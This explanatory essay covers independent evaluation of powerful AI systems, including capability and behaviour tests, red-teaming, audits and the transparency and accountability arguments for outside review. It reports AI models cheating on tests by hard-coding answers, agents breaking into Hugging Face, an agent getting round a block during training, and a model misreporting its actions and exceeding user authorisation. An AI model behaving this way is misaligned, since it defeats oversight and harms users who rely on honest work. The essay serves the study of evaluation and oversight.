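# Public transparency and accountability as reasons for independent evaluation of powerful AI systems

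## Who evaluates powerful AI systems

Independent evaluation of AI systems is the testing and review of AI models by people outside the companies that build them. It mostly covers large general-purpose models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. One reason supporters give for it is that citizens, customers and governments cannot know what these systems do, or hold their makers to account, if only the makers examine them.

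An evaluation is a structured test or review of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, how well its safeguards work, or how its developer manages risk. An evaluation is internal when the developer designs, runs and reports it, and external when people outside the company do the work, whether or not the company invited them, paid them or knew about it.

### What evaluators test

A capability test measures what a model can do when somebody tries hard to make it succeed. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind such tests, describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can, some action follows, such as withholding release. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview, Beth Barnes describes how her outside team tested OpenAI's GPT-4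 model. The team would give the model a task, such as taking a credit card and setting up a server to run a copy of itself, describe the available tools, and watch where it failed. Then they adjusted the tools and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web at the time, so a person acted as the browser and clicked where the model directed. Because people will fix a model's easy problems after release, the tests aim to estimate the most it could do with those problems fixed.

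Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4.5 model impossible programming tasks and told it to say so if a task was infeasible and not to hard-code answers to the tests. The model still cheated 35% of the time, a figure Barnes drew from Anthropic's own documentation. Such results need careful interpretation because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness, and it worries several of the researchers NPR interviewed for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

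Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a model from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and using software to monitor AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) while they work. Evaluators test safeguards by attacking them. METR, the non-profit that grew out of Barnes's team, reported in March 2026 that one of its staff members had spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

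Capability tests and safeguard tests examine the same model under different conditions, and their results are easy to confuse. OpenAI (2026) explains that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards, so they measure the model's underlying ability rather than the behaviour of the public version. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing results both with and without safeguards, which companies and outside evaluators have rarely measured together. A reader who has only one of these results cannot tell a harmless model from a dangerous one with effective safeguards.

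The last kind of evaluation examines the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how their staff use and monitor AI. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Testing a single model can't settle this, because the answer depends as much on who monitors the agents and what permissions the agents have as on the model.

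### Red-teaming, audits, investigations and researcher access

Red-teaming is a method rather than a separate kind of evaluation. Testers imitate an attacker and try to get around the safeguards or draw out harmful behaviour, as a METR staff member did at Anthropic. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers who fail have proved little, because a better attacker might succeed.

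In an audit, somebody compares a company's conduct or claims with a standard, and people outside the company rely on the verdict. AI evaluations have seldom done this. The closest practice among the big developers is what the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, calls a confirmatory assessment. An outsider re-runs the developer's tests, checks whether they measure the right thing (for example, whether a quiz about pathogens tests the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology), or reviews the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. But the standard the outsider uses is the developer's own framework. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, told a workshop in October 2024 that AI auditors lack protection against retaliation and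 have few standard procedures to follow.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the incident, with a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under METR's proposal for incident investigations, which Tom's Guide outlines in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and examine the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

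Researcher access is looser than any of these. A company lets outsiders use or inspect a system to pursue their own questions, and they do not have to give anyone a verdict. The access level is how much an outsider may see. It ranges from sending the model queries to inspecting its internals, its training data and the records of the staff who built it.

### Who does the work

Developers evaluate their own systems first. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's test results and decides whether a model has reached a capability level that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI reported that the group decided neither o3 nor o4-mini had reached that level. Internal teams know the system better than any outside evaluator will, and even the strongest advocates of outside evaluation do not propose eliminating them.

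Developers also hire outsiders to extend those teams, but still decide what the outsiders work on. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation. The contractor designs a specialised test or adds capacity in a busy period, and is not mainly there to check the company's claims. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts whom the company asks to look for new risks, roughly fits this description.

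The evaluators that come up repeatedly are small research organisations, most of them non-profits. Barnes founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral body should develop evaluations, and by early 2024 it had 20 employees, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR studies what models can do on their own and how much they can speed up AI research. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, though its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that AI companies give it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use of their models. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend),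 according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Commercial firms have entered the same market. Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's AI business, will evaluate models at Anthropic, and Goodfire, which builds tools for examining models' internal workings, will analyse training runs at OpenAI. Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data to AI developers, was the first outside evaluator the US AI Safety Institute authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Under that scheme, developers choose whether to share their results with the government.

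The US AI Safety Institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed agreements that let the American institute test new models before and after release. That November, the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Governments have an advantage in classified subjects such as weapons, where a developer may have neither the data nor the expertise to write a good test.

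In 2025 the rival laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, in part through long simulated conversations about difficult or high-stakes situations. Anthropic's reason for the exchange, quoted by VentureBeat, was that no single team can explore all the scenarios worth trying.

Some evaluators test models without being invited by the developer. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 and lists that work under "No company involvement", which was feasible because anyone can download those models. Academics also test commercial products through ordinary accounts. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop about attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that stole parts of a model in commercial use. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software have settled rules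 about whom to tell and when, but for AI, Carlini's procedure was to write a paper and put it online. Several speakers at the workshop wanted legal "safe harbors" for people who test AI systems in good faith, because existing protections cover security testing but do not clearly cover studies of, for example, bias or harmful output.

None of these labels is enough to establish whether an evaluator is independent. A strictly independent evaluator is an outsider, and the company it evaluates does not control its funding, selection, methods or conclusions. Actual evaluators meet this definition to different degrees.

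### Which systems count as high-impact

The debate over independent evaluation concerns "powerful" or "high-impact" systems, but people define these terms differently. Developers mostly define them by capability. Their safety frameworks set thresholds, such as giving substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a model that crosses one triggers further safeguards and review. OpenAI's framework at the time of o3 tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a "High" level in each.

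Another criterion is how many people use a system. Millions of people use general-purpose AI systems, so a fault that no weapons expert would notice, such as bias in how a model judges people, can do a great deal of harm. But this criterion is a poor guide to systems with no public users. Barnes warned in 2023 that deploying a system inside a laboratory could be almost as risky as deploying it to everyone, and METR's 2026 review was about such internal agents.

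Lawmakers want a measurable criterion. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold is crude, since a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. But it avoids the circularity of a capability criterion, which requires evaluating a model to learn whether it needs evaluating.

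### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini covers the models' data and training, the evaluations in each risk category, and the Safety Advisory Group's decision. Companies may also summarise outside testers' work in these cards. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI chooses whether to include them. NPR found that the cards can give little detail on how testers reached their results. Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites.

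A risk report is closer to a legal brief. In it a developer sets out the risks that its models pose and argues that they are acceptable, so a reader can attack the reasoning as well as the numbers. Anthropic's reports have separate parts on, among other things, the automation of AI research and the danger of chemical and biological weapons, and outsiders have reviewed some of these parts one at a time. METR's first such review, in 2025, drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, as METR (2025) describes. For the part on automated research in the report of February 2026, the reviewers had a version with five passages that the public one lacks, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). (METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a different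 sort of thing in spite of its name: outsiders wrote it, about four companies at once.)

### From informal pilots to evaluators on site

This work is very new. In 2022 and early 2023, Barnes's team, then part of a research non-profit called the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. It never had the final GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), so the testers corrected some of its mistakes by hand to see what it could do without them. In its public account, the team called the testing insufficient for many reasons. Some people still came to believe that the team, which renamed itself METR in December 2023, was overseeing the laboratories. METR said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements.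 METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the laboratories what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform deployment decisions.

In 2024 and 2025 it became typical for outside evaluators to test a nearly finished model for a short time. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints of o3 (saved versions from partway through training) and then the candidates for launch. Dave Kasten of the non-profit Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often got 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. They could not always reach firm conclusions. After testing OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, METR wrote that it "could not confidently upper-bound" what the model could do. Short tests continued in 2026, when SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model. Access has improved somewhat. In June 2026 METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails,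 along with the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer (METR, 2026).

A test just before release comes too late to cover what a company has already done with the model in-house, as METR had pointed out since January 2025. Evaluators began to work inside the companies in 2026. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who spends weeks or months at a company with some of the access that staff have. The three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring was an early, small example. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which had six people according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which brings in Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.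 Within days, critics complained that the access was much narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

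## The argument from transparency and accountability

Transparency and accountability are separate goals in the case for independent evaluation, though people often use the words as synonyms. A company can meet either goal without meeting the other.

### What the two words mean

A system or company is transparent when outsiders can get information about it that they can understand and check. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist.

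Bovens's definition of accountability requires a specific forum, and an actor that is not free to give whatever account it likes. A developer's system card doesn't meet that definition on its own, however detailed it is. The card can make a model more transparent, since anyone may read it. But the company addresses it to nobody in particular and largely decides what goes into it, and readers can't make the company answer their questions.

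Bovens is more lenient about obligation and consequences. An actor can take on the obligation voluntarily, for example by inviting an audit. Consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, which ruined the career of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism. They only have to be possible, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Many audit offices can expose waste but can't punish anyone for it, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible. METR and the other non-profit evaluators are in a similar position, except that it is often unclear who would apply the pressure.

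Accountability can also exist without transparency. Civil servants answer to their superiors, usually out of public view. A government that inspected an AI laboratory in secret, questioned its managers and could stop its projects would hold the laboratory accountable in the same way.

*The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (Fox, 2007) distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of both ideas. Transparency is "opaque" when the information an institution releases does not reveal how it behaves, and "clear" when the information is reliable and does reveal it. Accountability is "soft" when the institution only has to give answers, and "hard" when it also faces consequences. Bovens would not count the soft kind as accountability, because he thinks an actor that risks no consequences is merely providing information.

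Bovens was writing about public bodies, which owe citizens an account because citizens gave them their power. Voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to officials, and each body must explain its actions to whoever delegated power to it. Nobody elected OpenAI or Anthropic, but Bovens gives accountability two further purposes that apply more easily to companies. It checks concentrated power, and it helps organisations learn, because publicly examining one shows the others what examiners expect.

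### The argument in six premises

Supporters rarely set the argument out in full. A complete version needs six premises:

1. People whom powerful AI affects have a right to reliable information about it.
2. Developers' own evaluations cannot supply enough of that information.
3. Outsiders can obtain the rest and report it without bias.
4. Their findings become public.
5. The findings reach people who can use them.
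6. A forum can then impose consequences on the developer.

If the first five are true, independent evaluation informs the public. Accountability also requires the sixth, which implicitly requires a forum that can question the developer and judge its answers, because the forum could not otherwise impose consequences fairly.

The first premise is a moral claim, and the other five are empirical claims that can each be more or less true. If each of the five held independently in four cases out of five, all five would hold in only about one case in three. So the argument can be weak even when every step looks fairly plausible.

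There are two ways to defend the right to information, and one is to point to its results. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) describe AI governance as partly an information problem. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Users who understand these models can choose better products and put pressure on developers. Campaigners can argue for better standards, and lawmakers can write better rules. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues consider reliable information close to necessary for governing AI well, as it is for medicines, aircraft and nuclear power plants, but far from sufficient. This defence would lose most of its force if publishing information turned out to change nothing.

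The alternative argument is that people are owed the information, even if they do nothing with it. Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, argues that transparency is first an ethical obligation to the public and only secondarily a way of winning its trust. But Williams-Jones is writing about public policy, where authorities restrict people's freedom for the sake of collective goals. Applying the argument to a private company requires a further premise. The natural one is that AI developers expose people to risks without their consent.

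Accountability is possible without publication, because an evaluator could give its findings to a regulator in confidence and the regulator could act on them. This version of the argument replaces premises 4 and 5 with the single claim that the findings reach the forum. Under this version, the public is not informed, and citizens have to trust the regulator instead of the company.

### Finding more faults is a different goal

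Many people support outside testing because outsiders find faults that insiders miss. Anderljung and colleagues list this reason separately from verifying developers' claims. A model can behave in so many ways, and its inner workings are so hard to understand, that even a sincere developer is unlikely to find every important flaw. People with different expertise and motives will look for flaws in different places.

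Finding dangerous flaws so that the company can fix them is a good reason for outside testing, but it has little to do with the public. A contractor whom the company hires, supervises and binds to secrecy can find a flaw, and the company can fix it before anyone else hears of it. The contractor doesn't have to be independent or publish anything, and no forum has to exist to hold the company to account, as long as the contractor has enough skill and access and the company wants to fix the problem.

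Independent evaluation can be useful to the public even when it finds no new faults. If an outsider re-runs a developer's tests and gets the same results, the public has a better reason to believe the developer's numbers. Outside access also matters when a company knows about a fault and hides it. Anderljung and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which had data showing that its products were harmful and concealed the evidence for about fifty years. A more skilful search inside the companies would not have helped smokers, who needed someone outside to have the data and be free to talk about it.

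For example, one team of evaluators might spend three months inside a laboratory and write an excellent report that only a government may read, while another might spend a week with the same model and write a mediocre report that everyone may read.

The secret report is better for finding faults, provided that somebody tells the developer what is in it, but it is nearly useless for informing the public, who learn at most that it exists. If the public report is mediocre because it is shallow, it still does some good. Readers learn a few true things from it, and experts can point out what it missed if it describes its methods. A public report that is wrong, however, may do harm. Anderljung and colleagues warn that bad scrutiny can create a false sense of security, and cite the energy company Enron, whose auditors failed to uncover and report a continuing fraud.

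The secret report makes the company accountable under Bovens's definition if the government may question the company and restrict the model, but not if it may only read the report. Even when the government has those powers, voters are supposed to judge it and can't tell whether it ignored a warning. With the public report, the forum consists of customers, journalists and campaigners. Bovens calls this social accountability and doubts that it is always full accountability, because such groups often have no way to pass judgement or impose sanctions. They also have little to ask about if the report is shallow.

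So the government can use the secret report to hold a company accountable, and people can learn something from the public report, but neither report serves both purposes. Most real reports fall in between. For example, METR published its review of part of Anthropic's risk report in 2026, but its reviewers had seen passages that are not in the public version.

### External scrutiny and the ASPIRE requirements

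Anderljung and colleagues make one of the most developed cases for involving outsiders. They use "external scrutiny" to mean audits, red-teaming, academic research and any other work that produces information for governing AI and is done by people the developer does not employ. They want outsiders to establish what a model can do, how reliably it follows the intentions of its users and developer, and how it affects the world. They accept that developers bear the main responsibility for safety and that developers' own risk assessments are valuable, but they object to policy that rests on those assessments alone.

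Since outside scrutiny can fail, as it did at Enron, they set six requirements for it, whose initials spell ASPIRE.

Besides the finished product, evaluators need access to the base model (the version before the training that turns it into an assistant), the other parts of the deployed system, background information, and data on the model's effects. They also need to be able to fine-tune the model. More access raises the risk that somebody leaks or steals the model, so one proposal is to give evaluators controlled access through cloud services.

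The paper calls for a searching attitude, meaning that evaluators should hunt for problems instead of working through a checklist. Fixed tests are easy to game. For example, Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Evaluators should try to break a model and find the limits of its capabilities, which makes them more like scientists than auditors. To encourage this, the paper suggests having several teams test the same model and rewarding those that expose flaws.

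Proportionality means scrutiny should grow with risk. Signs of higher risk include greater capability, a novel design and a large number of people affected. Aviation regulators similarly examine a new aircraft more closely than a change to an existing one.

Independence requires the developer to give up some control over who the evaluators are and how they earn their money, which questions they ask and what methods they use, what access they get, and what happens to the results. Control of access is particularly powerful, because a company that can refuse access can veto any project that needs it.

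The last two requirements are resources and expertise. Evaluators need money, computing power and, above all, time. The paper recommends at least six months of outside scrutiny or red-teaming before the release of a leading model, following the precedent of GPT-4. SecureBio had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra in 2026. Expertise is hard to assemble because no single team knows everything relevant, and the people who know most about biological weapons may work for a few government bodies.

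Most of ASPIRE supports a single step in the argument, the claim that outsiders can obtain information and report it without bias. It covers publication only under independence, as part of how results are handled. None of its six requirements is that the public can use the findings or that a forum can act on them. Anderljung and colleagues do say that the results should inform decisions to train, release or recall a model, and they want lawmakers to require access. But accountability would need more than the good evaluation ASPIRE describes, because a developer could satisfy all six requirements, read a damning report and release the model anyway.

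### The American government's case in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on information policy, made a similar case in its March 2024 report on AI accountability. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of that report, grants that companies know their systems better than outsiders do and currently have more mature methods. It still concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because independent checks on management have proved necessary in other fields, people who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving, and continued public trust in the results requires independence.

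The chapter also contains a less familiar argument about internal evaluations. Firms often keep these private, and NTIA thinks that pressure to publish them could backfire. The Software Alliance, a trade group, had told the agency that firms will examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems if they must publish the results. If that is right, the most candid internal evaluations will stay private, and the public will need a separate evaluation written by someone else for publication. This is a strong reason to accept premise 2, because it applies even to companies that are honest and strict with themselves. It also means that critics who want an internal team to be completely candid and to publish everything may be asking for something impossible.

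NTIA suggests that an audit of an AI system should establish whether the system suits its purpose and performs as its maker claims, whether the maker has reduced the risks enough, and whether the data are good. The audit should also examine the organisation, including whether the system is reviewed internally by someone with enough authority who was not directly involved in building or running it. Because AI has few agreed standards, two audits may measure different things, so NTIA calls it critical that auditors disclose their scope and methods. Without that disclosure, readers can't compare audits or decide how much to believe them.

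NTIA goes somewhat further than Anderljung and colleagues towards consequences for companies. In *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), it recommends a mix of internal and independent evaluation. It says that the riskiest systems may need independent evaluation, and that legal requirements may be necessary to hold companies accountable for their choices. The agency leaves open which systems need independent evaluation, and it doesn't specify penalties in this part of the report.

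### Disclosure need not earn trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for more than two decades that people expect too much of transparency. She starts from the idea that trust is only worth having when it is well placed. Investors, for example, should not have put more trust in the fraudster Bernie Madoff. To place trust well, people have to judge whether somebody is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and published information often doesn't help them do that.

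O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. An organisation can mislead people in public as easily as in private, and its staff may write more blandly or shade the truth when they know everyone will read their work. In her part of O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), she adds that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where people with less time or knowledge often can't find, understand or assess it.

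Simplifying the content creates a new problem. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives the example of league tables that rank schools by exam passes. Parents can understand them, but only because the tables count a pass in any subject as worth the same. She concludes that the evidence a forum needs to hold an institution to account may differ from the evidence the public needs to decide whether to trust it. An evaluator's report on a model's ability to help with biological weapons could be exactly what a regulator wants but mean nothing to almost everyone else.

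O'Neill also observes that reported trust in British institutions fell while transparency and audit expanded. This is the weaker part of her case, because she herself distrusts polls about trust. People who tell pollsters that they don't trust doctors, she notes, still want their operations. Her *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* leaves open whether transparency fails to make institutions trustworthy, makes them trustworthy without making people trust them, or only seems to fail because the evidence is misleading.

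One reply is that the case for independent evaluation rests on informing people rather than on increasing their trust. If well-informed people decide to trust an AI company less, that is a success. This reply counts against defending evaluation as a way to reassure the public, but it doesn't answer O'Neill's point that information people can't assess leaves them uninformed.

A better reply is O'Neill's own proposal, "intelligent accountability", in which institutions explain their successes and failures to people who have the time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. O'Neill wants these people to make a substantive, independent judgement, which is close to what an independent evaluator does. Ordinary readers would then have to judge whether the evaluator is honest and competent instead of interpreting a biology test themselves. They can do this partly from the evaluator's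 record, its funding and what other experts say about it.

But this only moves the problem to the evaluator, as O'Neill recognises when she asks who audits the auditors. If readers can't find out who paid the evaluator or what the company stopped it from examining, they must blindly trust the evaluator as well as the company.

Williams-Jones's view offers another reply. If the public has a right to information, then transparency can be justified even if it doesn't increase trust. O'Neill could accept this and still ask what the public has a right to. In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research*, O'Neill (2004) asks whether duties of transparency are merely requirements to disclose, which overlook the need for real communication. A company could disclose 300 pages of technical results without telling most people anything. On either view, then, premise 5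 is necessary, and findings that nobody can understand don't satisfy the right in premise 1.

### Seeing a system is not governing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, challenge a different step in the argument. They think supporters of transparency reason that observing a system produces insight, and that insight produces the knowledge needed to govern it. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford 2018) sets out ten limits to the ideal of transparency. Some resemble O'Neill's, and others concern power, knowledge and time.

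They argue that exposure only works on people who are vulnerable to it. If an organisation doesn't change after everyone has seen what it does, the public may become more cynical. Fox similarly writes that transparency relies on shame and that the shameless may not care.

Ananny and Crawford point out that people can see inside a system without understanding it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to it but could not say precisely where the fault lay. A system also changes as its makers update it and its users find new things to do with it, so an inspection may reveal little about the system a few months later. Ananny and Crawford would rather hold the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software accountable than look for the truth inside the code.

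Much of this criticism supports independent evaluation. Its main target is the idea that publishing an algorithm or its data is enough. Evaluators mostly give a model tasks and watch what it does, which is close to the active experimentation that Ananny and Crawford recommend for learning about complex systems. In its 2026 review of four AI companies, METR also looked beyond the models, at how staff used AI agents and who monitored them. Answering the objection about time requires repeated evaluation, which costs more but is possible.

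The objection about power is harder to answer, because even an excellent test does not give anyone the authority to delay a release. The six-premise argument makes consequences a separate premise, so a supporter can agree with Ananny and Crawford that seeing how a system works is not the same as governing it. But the supporter then has to show that somebody will govern it, and better evaluation can't show that. Ananny and Crawford also ask whether a system should have been built at all if people with a complete view of it still can't explain its successes and failures. Most writing on evaluation leaves this question out.

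### Three positions

People who accept that the public should know about powerful AI disagree about what that implies. Versions of three positions appear in the comments that NTIA received in 2023 and in a policy paper that it quotes alongside them. Some of the organisations may have changed their views since.

Some people think disclosure by companies is enough. They deny premise 2, that developers' own evaluations fall short, and argue that insiders know the systems best and have reason to protect their reputations. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, came close to this view when it asked policymakers to encourage self-assessment by internal teams. NTIA reports that OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release.

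Others think independent evaluators are needed. Anderljung and colleagues and NTIA both value internal evaluation but won't rely on it alone. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release. The accounting firm PwC, which had a commercial interest because it sells assurance services, proposed requiring companies to disclose an outside assessment or explain that none had been done. Supporters of independent evaluation disagree about consequences. Some hope publicity will be enough, while others want laws as well.

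The remaining position is that only public authorities with sanctions create accountability. The campaign groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argued this in their *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* of August 2023, which NTIA quotes. They argued that self-regulation would fail to prevent harm from AI, as would any regime that relies on voluntary compliance or hands key tasks to industry. They especially criticised frameworks that depend on audits by the companies themselves or by contractors they pay, because they thought such audits tend to strengthen the largest companies and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. Their position is stricter than Bovens's definition of accountability, under which damage to a company's reputation can count as a consequence. The campaigners therefore disagree with supporters of independent evaluation mostly about premise 6, and about whether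 bad publicity can make a large AI company change what it does.

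## What companies' own evaluations can and cannot show

The argument's second premise is that developers' own evaluations cannot supply enough reliable information. A company has a motive to make its product look good, but that alone does not establish the premise, because developers' own tests sometimes lead them to make expensive decisions.

### The case for internal evaluation

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the large developers argue that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, because of what internal teams know about their systems.

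Much of that knowledge is hard to share with outsiders. To repeat a developer's test, an outsider may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often difficult to arrange. Some tests also depend on infrastructure that the company can't securely share. An internal team has all of this from the start. It can also compare many checkpoints, look up what was in the training data, and ask engineers why they made a change. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed hundreds of evaluation reports in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* and concluded that only developers can report authoritatively on where their training data came from, what their models cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

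Insiders can also respond quickly to problems during training, which an outside team that arrives shortly before a release can't do. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training got round a block and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

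Secrecy is another reason to keep tests in-house, since every additional person with access could leak something. The Forum wants outsiders to prove they can protect a model with weakened safeguards before they receive it. In biology or cybersecurity, even knowing which questions the model answered correctly might help an attacker.

Finally, the developer can fix what it finds. It can retrain the model, add a filter or cancel the release, whereas most outsiders can only recommend these steps. An internal team also doesn't have to negotiate access or confidentiality before it reports a fault to the people who can act on it.

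Internal evaluators also do not have to be the people who built the model. The Forum would let insiders do open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that run the main assessments. Banks and hospitals have internal auditors for similar reasons.

In their comments to NTIA in 2023, several industry groups opposed compulsory outside audits. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) collects their objections. TechNet, a technology trade group, thought it was premature to require independent audits. The Developers Alliance wanted accountability to be voluntary and companies to assess their own risks. HRPA, a human-resources association, pointed out that there were no mature, accepted standards for judging whether an AI system is biased, and feared that audits might deepen mistrust of these systems and violate intellectual property rights. The US Chamber of Commerce put the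 price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. As a compromise, the Software Alliance proposed that the law require companies to assess the impact of their systems but let them do it themselves.

The objection about cost is weak for the largest models. IBM estimates that it spent about $10 million in total on Granite 3 8B, a small model, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). A $300,000 audit would have added 3% to that, and the leading models cost far more to build. The objection is more serious for a small firm that uses somebody else's model to sort job applications, and NTIA accepts that requirements should reflect risk.

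The objection about standards has held up better. In August 2025 the Forum still said that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results were hard to compare. But a lack of standards is no reason to prefer a company's own results, which are as hard to interpret as an auditor's when there is no agreed way to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. NTIA also thought that requiring independent evaluations would give people an incentive to develop better ones, so without a requirement the field could take a long time to mature.

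### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a model because of its own tests. The company had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to carry out complex tasks with little human help, to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. On 28 September it said the model fell short of its standards for safety and alignment, as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

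Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became hard. But it had become worse in other ways. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, it tried to use external tools even when that was risky, and it went beyond what the user had authorised without checking first.

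OpenAI tested the model before launch, acted on the results, and gave up a flagship product a day before its annual developer conference. This is a strong example in favor of internal evaluation. The model's increased persistence and overstepping are probably connected, since a model that keeps trying has more opportunities to overstep. A team that controls the training has the best chance of getting the persistence without the overstepping.

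The public learned rather little from it, though. Jain told the Wall Street Journal the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the names and scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the model fell short, or whether earlier models would have passed. Jain also said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which leaves open what bar it sets for models only its staff use.

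The case is harder to generalise from because OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful at the time. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had paused some of its training only days before the announcement. The episode shows that internal tests can stop a release, but not how often they failed to stop one when they should have.

### How much a good report is worth

The verdict on GPT-6.1 Astra was bad news, which a company has little reason to invent, but most published evaluations contain good news. A good report is less reassuring the more often an unsafe model would have received the same report. The following numbers are made up for illustration.

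Suppose a reader thinks a model is 80% likely to be safe, and the company's tests give a good report to 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 such models, 80 are safe, and 76 of those get a good report. The other 20 are unsafe, and 12 of those get a good report too. Since 76 of the 88 good reports are about safe models, a good report should raise the reader's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to about 86%.

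If the examiner gives a good report to only 10% of unsafe models, two of the 20 unsafe models get through, and 76 of the 78 models with good reports are safe. The chance that a model with a good report is unsafe then falls from about 14% to less than 3%.

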